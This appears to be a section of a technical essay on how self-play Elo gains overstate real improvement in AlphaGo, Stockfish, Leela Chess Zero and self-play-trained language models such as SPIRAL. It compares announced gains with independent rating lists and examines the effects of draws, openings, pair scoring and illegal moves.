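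The 2016 tournament gives another estimate, because some programs played both with and without a handicap. Four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458. Under the unusual rules of those games, four stones amounted to three free moves, so each free move was worth about 150 to 200 points.

If a stone were worth 200 points at every level, Master's three-stone advantage would be worth about 600 points, and the 1,119-point gap would be inflated by a factor of nearly 2. But pookpooi thought a stone might be worth more between stronger players, which is plausible because they waste less of the advantage. Silver later said that each version had beaten its predecessor at three stones, so an even contest may have required more than three. The gap therefore works out to at most 373 points per stone, and we can't tell from the handicap results how much of it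 is inflation.

Silver had already warned in Wuzhen that handicap stones between programs might not translate directly to handicaps against humans. Professionals there suggested that one reason was AlphaGo's tendency to play safe moves when it is ahead, even if they give up points, so a version that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent catch up. AlphaGo had just beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point.

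Silver gave a fuller answer in a Reddit question session in October 2017, which pookpooi quoted in the thread *AlphaGo second paper released*. DeepMind hadn't played handicap games against humans or trained the networks for handicap play. Silver added that because AlphaGo learned from self-play, it was "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself". He therefore thought the handicap results couldn't be meaningfully generalised to games against humans.

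This warning applies to the Elo ratings too. Lee, Master and Zero are different programs, so their games aren't strictly self-play, but they come from the same line of development. If each is especially good at beating the others, the rating gaps between them overstate the gains against humans, though Silver didn't say by how much.

Some professionals also thought the gap to humans was smaller than the handicap claim implied. AlphaGo Lee had already beaten Lee Sedol 4–1 without a handicap, so if Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, it should have been able to give top professionals at least three stones. The same thread quotes several professionals discussing Master's 60 online wins. Shin expected to win about half the time with two stones, and Park thought professionals would still win with two. But they were guessing about games nobody had played, and may have been too confident.

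Leela Zero's games show that a single handicap result can be misleading. According to a participant in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, it easily beat the professional Haylee in an even game and when giving two stones, but played silly moves and lost easily when giving three. A program trained only on even games may play badly from a poor starting position, so its handicap results partly measure how well it plays unfamiliar positions.

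### Comparisons with human ratings

DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), showed a bar chart with AlphaGo Zero above 5,000 and described Elo ratings as a measure of relative skill, but it didn't mention the anchors or self-play bias. Two months later, the blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) described a rating of 5,185 as over 1,500 points above the best humans. It cited this margin and a similar one in shogi to argue that DeepMind had achieved more in Go and shogi than in chess, where its program was less than 700 points ahead of humans.

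Comparing AlphaGo Zero with human players by Elo assumes that a rating gap means the same thing at the top of the Go scale as it does among humans. If so, with a 1,585-point lead over a player rated 3,600, AlphaGo Zero would lose about one game in 9,200. No human has played AlphaGo Zero in a published game, and a realistic match would be far too short to test that prediction. Even 100 straight wins would not reliably distinguish a 1,585-point lead from a 1,000-point one.

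Converting the gap to stones also gives strange results. John Fairbairn, a participant in the 2018 thread, estimated that the 600 points between Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were worth close to three stones. At 200 points per stone, AlphaGo Zero would be nearly eight stones stronger than a top professional. Won, one of the professionals who discussed Master's games, said that no version of AlphaGo could give a professional a six-stone handicap. Before AlphaGo, some professionals reportedly thought that four stones would be enough against perfect play. Either these professionals were wrong, stones are worth far more points near perfect play, or the rating gap is inflated, and more than one of these could be true.

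In January 2026, *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, the QZero paper, still compared AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 with ratings of 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals. Its chart puts QZero at 2,000 to 2,100, an estimate based on the program's 5-dan rank on an online platform. The paper therefore combines an estimate from an amateur ranking system, a rating from a DeepMind tournament and a recent list of professional ratings. These aren't directly comparable even though they share a unit, particularly since DeepMind's scale is anchored to Fan Hui's 2015 rating.

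One of the QZero paper's AlphaGo figures also appears to be wrong. It lists AlphaGo without tree search at about 2,200 and cites the 2016 paper, but Silver, Huang and colleagues rated the policy network playing alone at 1,517. The nearest figure in their table of AlphaGo variants is 2,177, for a version that searched but didn't play out games to the end. Using 1,517, QZero would be about 500 points ahead of AlphaGo's network instead of slightly behind it, if the conversion from QZero's online rank is sound.

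AlphaGo Zero is certainly stronger than human professionals. Master won all 60 of its online games against them, and Zero then beat Master 89–11. If top humans are rated 3,600, Master's results support adding at least 516 points, and Zero's match against Master adds about 363. That puts AlphaGo Zero at roughly 4,500 or above, though the last 363 points come from a match between related programs. The remaining 700 or so points of its 5,185 rating may be real, but the evidence for them is the unpublished scores of a tournament between AlphaGo programs.

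Further progress would be even harder to measure against people. In *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Silver predicts that later systems will keep beating their predecessors 100–0 for at least a human lifetime. Each 100–0 result would justify adding at least 600 points to a chained rating, but a professional who already lost every game would simply keep losing every game to each new system.

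## Comparing chess engines' self-play gains with independent rating lists

Chess engines allow a more direct comparison between self-play gains and outside results than AlphaGo did. Stockfish's developers publish a self-play gain with each release, and several hobbyists outside the project then rate the release against other engines over thousands of games.

Volunteers propose changes to Stockfish's code, and its neural network learns from positions that Leela Chess Zero has evaluated, so Stockfish does not train by self-play. But its developers decide which changes to accept, and measure releases, by playing Stockfish versions against each other. Their published gains are therefore self-play ratings and could be inflated in the same way.

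### Fishtest and the regression tests

Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, runs on volunteers' computers. A version with a proposed change plays the current version in fast games and, if it passes, in slower ones. Each test continues until a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the results fit a small assumed gain than no gain, reaches +2.94 or −2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, each kind of wrong decision has a chance of about 5%.

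The thread *Stockfish* on the Open Chess forum records a typical change from May 2025. The change passed the fast test with a gain of 3.4 points over 31,648 games, and the slow test with a gain of 1.2 points over 177,720 games. Another change only simplified the code, so it had to pass a test that checked it didn't make the engine weaker.

Fishtest is therefore a promotion gate, so adding up the gains of all accepted changes would inflate the total, as it did for Leela Zero. The developers avoid this by measuring Elo separately, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains. In these regression tests, the current development version plays an earlier release directly. Each test lasts 60,000 games, according to Jouni Uski's *Stockfish 5 months progress?*. A forum reply in Uski's *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) quotes gains of 44.8 ± 1.3 and 40.5 ± 1.3 points against Stockfish 17. The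 lower figure appears to come from the test with eight processor cores per engine.

A long direct match between the old and new versions, using fresh games, removes both selection bias and the error that builds up when successive gains are added together. If the self-play gain still exceeds the gain on independent rating lists, the excess must come from playing a related engine or from the match conditions.

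The release announcements give these figures:

- Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many game pairs as it lost.
- Stockfish 17.1 gained up to 20 points over its predecessor, with a pair ratio close to 2.
- Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, with a ratio of 4.
- Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18, with a ratio above 3.

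A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. "Up to" means the developers quote their best result, and other conditions may give less. The developers announced no figure for version 18 over 17.1, but subtracting 20 from 46 gives an estimate of about 26 points. The estimate is rough because the two maxima may come from different conditions.

### The independent lists and their pools

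CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, runs one list at 40 moves in 15 minutes or a similar speed, a faster blitz list and several lists for chess variants. It calculates ratings with BayesElo. Stefan Pohl runs SPCC alone. In Pohl (2026), *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, each of 16 engines plays 1,000 games against every other, at three minutes per game plus one second per move. Schröder (2026), *Diary STC rating list*, uses a much faster speed, 40 moves in 10 seconds, and has a new Stockfish play 3,000 games against each of nine opponents. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates every major Stockfish release at three speeds, also with a form of BayesElo.

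Independent testers sometimes measure an engine against its own past versions. According to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), the site plays each Stockfish development version 20,000 times against Stockfish 14, and newer tests use Stockfish 15. These games can confirm the Stockfish project's own measurements, but they can't reveal skills that work only against Stockfish.

The other lists also include some related engines. SPCC's January 2026 pool contained both Stockfish 17.1 and the newest development version. Each played 1,000 games against the other and 14,000 against the same 14 other engines. The games against other engines measure the gap between the two versions about as precisely as 7,000 direct games would, so the direct match has a weight of about one-eighth. If the direct match had shown a 46-point gap, leaving it out would reduce SPCC's overall gap from 22 points to about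 19.

Schröder's nine opponents include Stockfish 15, so his results allow a rough test of whether new Stockfish versions do especially well against it. Obsidian 16, another engine in the pool, performed about 7 points better than Stockfish 15 on average against five outside engines, but about 15 points better against the January development version and Stockfish 18. New Stockfish versions may therefore have an extra advantage of about 8 points against their ancestor, with a standard error of about 4. Averaged over nine opponents, that would raise a new version's rating by only about 1 point.

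CCRL's full list contains many Stockfish versions and engines derived from them. In Chesskobra's thread *ShahChess no. 1 on CCRL?*, the top engine is ShashChess, a modified Stockfish.

### Announced gains beside the lists

The table shows each announced gain divided by the gain on a rating list. The margins are at 95% confidence and combine the published margins of both versions, treating them as independent. Computer Chess Index gives no margins. Its three figures are for games of 8 seconds, 60 seconds and 2 minutes 24 seconds, with small increments per move.

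| Releases | Announced gain | List and speed | Openings | Gain on list | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | 46 | Computer Chess Index, three speeds | 8-move book | 7 / 10 / 17 | 6.6 / 4.6 / 2.7 |
| 16 to 17 | 46 | CCRL, 40 moves in 15 min, 4 cores | ordinary | 0 ± 17 | at least 2.7 |
| 17 to 17.1 | 20 | Computer Chess Index, three speeds | 8-move book | 2 / 10 / 8 | 10 / 2.0 / 2.5 |
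| 17 to 18 | 46 | Computer Chess Index, three speeds | 8-move book | 31 / 10 / 27 | 1.5 / 4.6 / 1.7 |
| 17.1 to 18 | about 26 | Computer Chess Index, three speeds | 8-move book | 29 / 0 / 19 | 0.9 / – / 1.4 |
| 17.1 to 18 | about 26 | SPCC, 3 min + 1 s | favour White | 22 ± 6 | 1.2 |
| 17.1 to 18 | about 26 | Schröder, development version | not named | 26 ± 5 | 1.0 |
| 17.1 to 18 | about 26 | Schröder, release version | not named | 28 ± 3 | 0.9 |
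| 17.1 to 18 | about 26 | CCRL Fischer Random, 40 moves in 2 min | general books | 22 ± 16 | 1.2 |
| 18 to 19 | 44 | CCRL, 40 moves in 15 min | ordinary | games just starting | – |

Some of these figures are for pre-release versions. CCRL's figure for version 16 comes from a development version about two weeks older than the release. SPCC's figure and Schröder's first figure for version 18 come from versions dated 10 and 11 January 2026, about three weeks before the release. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* gives Schröder's result for the finished version.

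In Fischer Random chess, the pieces on the back rank start in shuffled positions. The two CCRL ratings for that variant come from *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) and *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026). There is no factor yet for Stockfish 19 because CCRL was only starting the engine's games on the day of its release, according to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026).

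The inflation in Stockfish's self-play gains varies. Nearly all of the announced gain from Stockfish 17.1 to 18 appears on SPCC and Schröder's list. Similarly, Mehmet Karaman pointed out in Pohl's *SPCC* thread in May 2020 that a development version's lead over Stockfish 11 equaled its lead in the project's regression test.

From Stockfish 16 to 17, by contrast, the factors look as large as Leela Zero's, but they are uncertain. Computer Chess Index sometimes rates a new release below the previous one. At 60 seconds, for example, it has Stockfish 15.1 nine points below version 15, so a gain of 7 or 10 points may be mostly noise. Averaged over its three speeds, the gains are 11 points from 16 to 17 and 23 from 17 to 18, which give factors of about 4 and 2.

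### Openings and draws

Much of the difference between the lists may come from their openings. Top engines draw nearly all their games against each other from ordinary openings. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better but leads by only about 60 Elo points.

Stockfish's developers therefore use openings that give one side a clear advantage, often from Pohl's Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO) collection. SPCC also uses this collection. In SPCC's January tournament, White won 49.7% of the games, Black won 0.8% and the rest were draws.

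The effect of ordinary openings on the 46 points announced for Stockfish 17 can be estimated from its pair ratio of 4.5. Decisive games are rare from such openings, so a pair almost never contains two of them, and the ratio of games won to games lost is about the same as the pair ratio. If that ratio stayed at 4.5, the lead would depend on the draw rate d:

score = ½ + (1 − d)/2 × (4.5 − 1)/(4.5 + 1)

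This gives a lead of about 35 points with 84% draws, 13 with 94%, and 7 with 97%. In *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022), John Kominek estimated that equally strong engines on CCRL draw 94% of their games with one processor core and 97% with four. Draws alone could therefore explain why the gains from Stockfish 16 to 17 are small on CCRL and Computer Chess Index, even if Stockfish is no better against its own relatives than against other engines.

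This estimate is rough because lists measure most of a gain against weaker engines, which draw less often. The ratio might also change with the openings. In *The Stockfish ELO problem*, Schröder argued that unusual openings favour Stockfish's search. If so, the agreement between SPCC and the announcements shows that the gain carries over to other opponents in this type of opening, but it may not do so in ordinary openings.

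Computer Chess Index doesn't fit this explanation well. It used the same opening book throughout, yet version 18 gained 29 points over 17.1 at the fastest speed. Without error margins, it's hard to tell whether that is a real effect.

### Scoring the same games in pairs

The size of the lead on SPCC also depends heavily on the scoring method. The January development version leads Stockfish 17.1 by 22 points when each game is scored separately. When Pohl rescores the same games in pairs, counting each pair as a single win, draw or loss, the lead becomes 68 points.

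With unbalanced openings, the stronger engine often wins a pair by winning with White and drawing with Black. That is 1½ points out of 2, or 75% by game, but 100% by pair. If each side wins with White, the pair is drawn. Scoring by pair therefore roughly doubles an engine's distance from 50%, as these SPCC results show:

| Version | Score by game | Score by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Development version, 10 January 2026 | 67.9% | 85.2% |
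| Stockfish 17.1 | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Difference in percentage points | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Difference in Elo points | 22 | 68 |

The Elo formula increases the difference further. One percentage point is worth about 8 Elo points at a 66% score but about 12 at 82%, which is 1.5 times as much. Combined with the doubled score difference, this makes the Elo gap about three times as large, close to the ratio of 68 to 22.

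In a match that Uski posted between two Stockfish versions, counting results by game pairs instead of single games roughly doubled the measured lead. The November 2025 version scored 1,605 wins, 1,012 losses and 2,285 draws against Stockfish 17, a lead of 42 Elo points. Counted in pairs, the same games gave it 773 wins, 183 losses and 1,495 draws, a lead of 85 points.

Both scoring methods are valid, and the larger gaps from scoring by pair aren't necessarily inflated. Pohl reports that scoring by pair increases gaps by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on average, while error margins grow by a factor of only about 1.4, so it separates engines more reliably. But an announced gain scored by game shouldn't be divided by a list gain scored by pair. For Stockfish 18, that ratio would be 26/68, or about 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that the engine gained far more against outsiders than against itself.

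### Compression in BayesElo

In Schröder's thread *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021), Larry Kaufman of the Komodo chess engine team gave another reason for small gains on CCRL. BayesElo compresses rating gaps compared with the ordinary Elo formula, and does so more as draws become more common. Kaufman thought the compression had been perhaps 10% a few years earlier but might by then be halving the gains of new top versions.

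BayesElo treats a draw as a separate outcome with its own probability, so its conversion from scores to ratings depends on how often equal players draw. Suppose they draw 80% of their games:

| Score against the field | Lead by the Elo formula | Lead by BayesElo |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 65 |
| 75% | 191 | 140 |
| 77% | 210 | 150 |

If a new version improves its score from 75% to 77%, it gains 19 points by the ordinary formula but only 10 by BayesElo, roughly the halving that Kaufman suspected. Near a 60% score, which is typical for Stockfish on CCRL, a small gain is about a fifth smaller by BayesElo than by the ordinary formula at this draw rate. SPCC uses Ordo, which follows the ordinary formula, so SPCC and CCRL differ in rating program as well as in openings and opponents.

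### Time control

Engines make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so the rating gaps between them usually shrink in slower games. In De Billoëz's thread *Real engine ELO* (2026), Kominek describes tests in which Stockfish versions searched a fixed number of positions per move. Since version 12, the differences between releases have been largest at roughly 16,000 to 260,000 positions per move, which is very fast play on modern hardware. A gain measured in fast games may therefore look smaller on a rating list that uses slower games, even if every game is between Stockfish versions.

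Ratings from different speeds also need games that connect them. Kominek had all the Stockfish versions play each other at up to about 260,000 positions per move. Above that, each version played only against itself with a different search limit. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3,600. Kominek doubted that the old versions were stronger, and later games between versions 10 and 11 supported that doubt. At about 537 million positions per move, Stockfish 11 beat Stockfish 10 with 123 wins, 50 losses and 475 draws, although version 10 had the higher self-play rating.

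A newer version with fewer weaknesses gives a stronger copy of itself less to exploit, so its self-play curve can rise more slowly even if it plays better chess. The published error margins would not show that the curve is misleading, because they account for luck in the games but not for missing matches between versions.

Kominek prefers "compression" and "dilation" to "inflation" for engine lists, because jointly fitted ratings don't drift slowly the way human ratings do. These terms describe the effects of time, openings and draws well, since these factors can shrink or stretch the gap between two versions without favouring related opponents over unrelated ones.

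### The effect of different opponents

To isolate the effect of opponents, a tester would have to play both versions against related and unrelated engines under the same conditions. None of the lists does this, but SPCC comes close for version 18. Its openings resemble the project's own, and the 22-point gain on its list is compatible with the announced difference of about 26, which suggests that any opponent effect is small.

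Matches against Leela Chess Zero suggest that self-play can also understate an improvement against some opponents, a possibility CRoberson raised. In Schröder's tests, Leela scored 55.8% in 3,000 games against Stockfish 17.1 but only 49.3% in 3,000 games against Stockfish 18. Stockfish therefore gained about 45 points against Leela, with a 95% margin of about 9, compared with 28 points on Schröder's list as a whole.

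Forum members argued about whether it was fair to give Leela a powerful graphics card while Stockfish used one processor core. This hardware difference matters for deciding which engine is stronger, but not for measuring Stockfish's gain, as long as Schröder used the same settings in both matches.

A better reason for caution is that Leela isn't fully independent of Stockfish, whose networks learn from Leela's evaluations. This training could have taught Stockfish to handle Leela's style, much as ELF's games may have helped Leela Zero against ELF. In 2021, Kaufman found the opposite pattern when testing engines rated from about 2,000 up to the strongest of the time. The rating gaps between engines were about a third smaller when measured against Leela than on the usual lists. That result covers many different engines, while Schröder's concerns two Stockfish versions at the top of the scale.

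The choice of opponents can also change the measured rating gap between two unrelated engines. Kominek rated Stockfish 15 and Komodo Dragon 3.1 using their CCRL games against the same 14 engines and against each other. Stockfish came out 4 points ahead overall, but 31 ahead in the direct match. Dragon did relatively well against weak engines, while Stockfish did better against strong ones. The direct match had only 56 games, with 5 Stockfish wins and 51 draws, so the 31-point lead has a margin of error of about 26 points.

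### Leela Chess Zero's self-play ratings

Leela Chess Zero, unlike Stockfish, learns from its own games, and its self-play ratings were much further from its outside results than Stockfish's were. AlwaysHasIt's *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)* listed many networks' self-play ratings beside their estimated ratings on CCRL's former list at 40 moves in 4 minutes.

Most networks played 150 one-minute games against conventional engines of similar strength. Networks competing for a new high played 300, and those entered in competitions played 600. AlwaysHasIt used a fitted curve to convert the results to the CCRL scale and estimated the error in comparing two networks at about ±20 points.

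The list has both ratings for 42 networks numbered between 41350 and 42700. The pairs below show how much the factor depends on which networks are compared:

| Networks | Self-play gain | Estimated CCRL gain | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41350 to 42700 | 3,028 to 3,275: 247 | 3,418 to 3,492: 74 | 3.3 |
| 41400 to 42400 | 3,024 to 3,212: 188 | 3,433 to 3,485: 52 | 3.6 |
| 42000 to 42700 | 3,154 to 3,275: 121 | 3,487 to 3,492: 5 | 24 |
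| 41700 to 42600 | 3,103 to 3,244: 141 | 3,463 to 3,461: −2 | none |

Network 42700 has the highest CCRL estimate of the 42, so part of its lead is probably luck. Averaging neighbouring networks reduces this problem. Here they are in order, in six groups of seven:

| Networks | Average self-play rating | Average CCRL estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 41350–41600 | 3,045 | 3,424 |
| 41650–41800 | 3,115 | 3,445 |
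| 41825–41958 | 3,142 | 3,452 |
| 41975–42125 | 3,168 | 3,469 |
| 42150–42300 | 3,195 | 3,460 |
| 42350–42700 | 3,239 | 3,472 |

From the first group to the last, the self-play average rises 194 points and the CCRL estimate rises 48, so the self-play gain is about 4 times the CCRL gain. Based on the scatter within those groups, the CCRL gain has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, which gives a range of roughly 3 to 6 for that ratio.

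Most of Leela's gain on the CCRL estimate came early. Between the first and fourth groups, Leela gained 123 points in self-play, 2.7 times its 45-point gain on the CCRL estimate. After that, it gained 71 points in self-play but only 3 on the CCRL estimate. Judged by self-play alone, Leela would have seemed to be improving steadily when its CCRL estimate had almost levelled off.

BayesElo's compression could explain some of the difference, because the estimates are on CCRL's scale. Correcting for 10% compression would lower the factor from 4.0 to about 3.6, and even 50% compression would leave it at about 2. Differences in openings and search time between the project's matches and AlwaysHasIt's may explain more of the difference.

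The project had abandoned its 55% gate in 2018, so lucky promotions are a less likely cause than they were for Leela Zero. If the self-play column still came from a chain of matches, accumulated noise could also have shifted the total. The other likely cause is that each network learned from games between Leela networks and got better at beating that style. AlwaysHasIt's figures can't separate these causes, but if a direct match between networks 41350 and 42700 gave a lead near 247 points, it would suggest that chaining the matches had added little error.

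### Reading a release announcement

1. Find the baseline, the number of games and the conditions behind the quoted gain. "Up to 46 points" is a maximum, so look for the result at the speed and number of cores you plan to use.

2. Check whether the gain counts games or pairs, and record the openings and the draw rate. If the announcement gives a pair ratio, use the draw formula above to estimate the gain from ordinary openings.

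3. Take both versions' ratings from the same edition of a list, preferably one with similar openings. CCRL's Fischer Random rating for Stockfish 18 fell from 4,103 in February 2026 to 4,093 in September as the list grew, so mixing editions can create or hide a small gain.

4. Combine the two error margins. With ±4 on each version, the gap has a margin of about ±6. Stockfish's documentation treats overlapping margins as a sign that a difference isn't significant, but this rule is too strict. A 7-point gap would be significant here even though the margins overlap.

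5. Look for relatives in the list's pool and estimate how much weight their games have. One old version among nine opponents makes little difference, but a test against Stockfish 15 alone is still self-play, whoever runs it.

6. If the list shows a much smaller gain, look for a direct match between the two versions under the list's own conditions, or play one. If that match also shows a small gain, the conditions explain the shortfall. If it shows the full gain, the opponents do.

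Stockfish 19 has an announced gain of up to 44 points and a pair ratio above 3. With a ratio of 3 and 94% draws, ordinary openings would give a gain of about 10 points, which is less than the error on most CCRL comparisons. Even a CCRL gain of zero would therefore be weak evidence of inflation. SPCC uses openings closer to the project's own and has an error margin of about 6 points, so a gain of only 20 points there would be a good reason to run the direct match.

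## Language models that play games with fixed rules against themselves

The checks from Go and chess also apply to language models that train by playing games whose rules decide the winner. The model reads a description of the position and writes some reasoning and a move, and a program checks the move and updates the game. Unlike a chess engine, a language model can lose by naming an occupied square or writing its move in a form the program can't read. A rising rating may therefore reflect fewer such mistakes rather than better play.

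### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model plays both sides of a game, and the prompt tells it which player it is. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, and training makes the winner's responses more likely. Since both sides use the same network, the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner.

In some games, one seat has an advantage, as the first player does in noughts and crosses. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the reward for each seat in each game, and train on the difference between the actual reward and that average. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its score on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%.

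A model's win rate against its current self contains no information about progress. One seat's win is the other's loss, so the two win rates always average 50%:

| Training step | First seat wins | Second seat wins | Wins against Gemini-2.0-Flash | Moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7% | 57.3% | 12.5% | 1.69 |
| 128 | 48.7% | 51.3% | 28.5% | 7.63 |
| 256 | 53.2% | 46.8% | 51.8% | 8.47 |
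| 400 | 62.4% | 37.6% | 67.4% | 9.55 |

The self-play model played against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a commercial Google model, as an outside opponent. Its results against Gemini improved greatly, while its average against itself stayed at 50%.

A past version is more useful as an opponent because it stays the same. Liu and colleagues also give the model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier: 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. These near-even scores correspond to leads of 16, 12 and 6 Elo points. A run of 400 steps contains 25 of these 16-step intervals, and adding up their leads, with the missing ones interpolated, gives a total gain of about 260 points.

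That total could be inflated in the same way as Leela Zero's, because a version's gain may come entirely from exploiting its predecessor's habits, such as calling too many bets in poker.

### An inflation factor for SPIRAL

Liu and colleagues trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (in which each player gets one card from a three-card deck) and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources that they value differently. The main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion parameters that its developers had not tuned to follow instructions. Training took about 25 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

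The next table shows win rates against Gemini-2.0-Flash. The last three games were not part of the training.

| Game | Base model | After self-play | Instruction-tuned model | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 17.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 24.5% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 31.3% |
| Negotiation | 15.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% | 8.2% |
| Snake | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% | – |
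| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% | – |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% | – |

In the three training games, self-play brought gains of 299, 252 and 172 Elo points, an average of 241. Dividing the chained gain by this average gives

inflation factor = 260 / 241 ≈ 1.1

The estimate shows no sign of inflation like the fourfold or fivefold inflation in Leela Zero's ratings, but it is very rough. A change of one percentage point in the win rate shifts the Elo difference by about 7 points per link, or 174 over 25 links. If the three published win rates were all off by one percentage point in the same direction, the inflation factor could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8. The win rates may also come from a run on Kuhn poker alone, because Liu and colleagues print them beside a run that used only that game.

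The checkpoint results in the earlier table imply a different factor. A rise from 12.5% to 67.4% is a gain of 464 points, which would put the factor at about 0.6. But every poker and negotiation percentage behind those averages is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests only 16 games each. The error on the 464 points would then be about 90. The 241 points from the other table are more reliable because that table must include at least 400 games per entry, the fewest that can produce a win rate of 0.2%.

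Averages across games can also mislead. In Pig Dice, players roll a die to collect points and lose the turn's points if they roll a 1. A win rate of 98% or more in a game with so much luck suggests that Gemini had a serious flaw, such as never stopping in time. One model trained only on negotiation beat Gemini in 98.6% of these games but won only 1.1% of its games against two other game-trained models. Without Pig Dice, the self-play model averages 51.4% and the instruction-tuned model 49.6%. In the three training games alone, the instruction-tuned model is slightly ahead, so ordinary instruction tuning may also provide much of the base model's gain.

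### Earlier and later studies

An earlier study, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), also reported both kinds of result. It used Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word and the defender tries to guess it. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models to imitate games by OpenAI's GPT-4, then ran three rounds of self-play. Win rates against GPT-4 rose each round, and later defenders did better against the attackers. The paper shows these results only in charts, which can't be read precisely enough to calculate an inflation factor. GPT-4 was also not a fully independent opponent, because the models had trained on its games, as Leela Zero had on ELF's.

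None of the later studies seems to report both a model's gain against its own past versions and the same model's gain against outside opponents. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) tests its model in six games against four outside opponents, namely a random player, a search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *MARSHAL* (2025) emphasises how well game skills carry over to systems of several cooperating models, and *Stratagem* (2026) reports scores on reasoning tests.

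The missing measurement would take fairly little compute. For SPIRAL, a few hundred games between the versions from steps 128 and 400, plus a few hundred by each against the same outside opponent, would give a much better estimate of the inflation factor. Step 128 is a better starting point than step 0, when the model could hardly finish a game.

### Reasoning tests and fixed training opponents

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether playing games improves reasoning on other tasks. They averaged scores over eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger Qwen model.

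| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Three repeat runs with the smallest Qwen model averaged 44.5 ± 0.5, so its gain did not come from a single lucky run. These tests have no opponent, so a model can't raise its score by exploiting patterns in a related model's play. They also measure a different skill from winning at poker, so gains on them can't serve as the denominator of an inflation factor.

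The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two that had already been trained further gained 1.4 and 2. One likely reason is that self-play teaches a base model to write complete answers in the required form, which the other two could already do.

Training against a fixed opponent gave much worse test results than self-play. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its test average was 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0. A copy trained against a Mistral model averaged 29.6, while a copy trained through self-play on the same game averaged 43.4.

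Liu and colleagues interpret the rise in win rate to 62.5% as exploitation of a fixed opponent, and the steady 50–52% in self-play as continued learning. The win rates alone don't support this. Any model that improves will win more often against a fixed opponent, as the self-play model did against Gemini-2.0-Flash, and a model that plays its recent self will stay near 50% whether it is learning or not. The test scores are better evidence that the two kinds of training taught different things. Finding out whether the Gemini-trained model's poker skill was specific to Gemini would require testing it against a third player.

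### Illegal moves

Many of the base model's early games must have ended in errors. A legal game of noughts and crosses takes at least five moves, and a hand of Kuhn poker takes at least two. Even if every negotiation ended after one move, an equal mix of the three games would average about 2.7 moves, but the recorded average was 1.69. The base model also did worse than random play in noughts and crosses and in poker. At step 0 the second player won more often, as it should if errors ended many games, because the first player has the first chance to make a fatal mistake.

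Fewer forfeits can look like better play. Suppose an old version forfeits 20% of its games through illegal moves and the new one 2%, never both in the same game, and they play equally well in the other 78%. The new version then scores

0.20 + ½ × 0.78 = 0.59

or 59%, which puts it 63 Elo points ahead although its legal moves are no better.

This gain doesn't disappear against outsiders, but its size depends on who they are. The table assumes an outsider that never forfeits:

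| Share of completed games that both versions win | Old version's score | New version's score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 9.8% | 39 |
| 50% | 40% | 49% | 63 |
| 90% | 72% | 88.2% | 185 |

Learning to follow the rules is a useful improvement, but it can raise a model's rating only until the model stops forfeiting games. A steep rise in rating during this period is therefore a poor guide to the model's later progress.

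*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a real example, although its training used single moves instead of self-play. An untrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters forfeited 121 of its 160 games and had an Elo rating of 1287. The trained copy forfeited none of its 154 games and had a rating of 1525. Among evenly matched players, forfeiting 76% of games would by itself lower a player's rating by more than 300 points, so the 238-point gap doesn't show that the trained model chooses better moves. The study therefore also compares each move with perfect play. In completed games, the trained model chose an optimal move 77% of the time. The untrained model finished too few games for the study to give the same figure.

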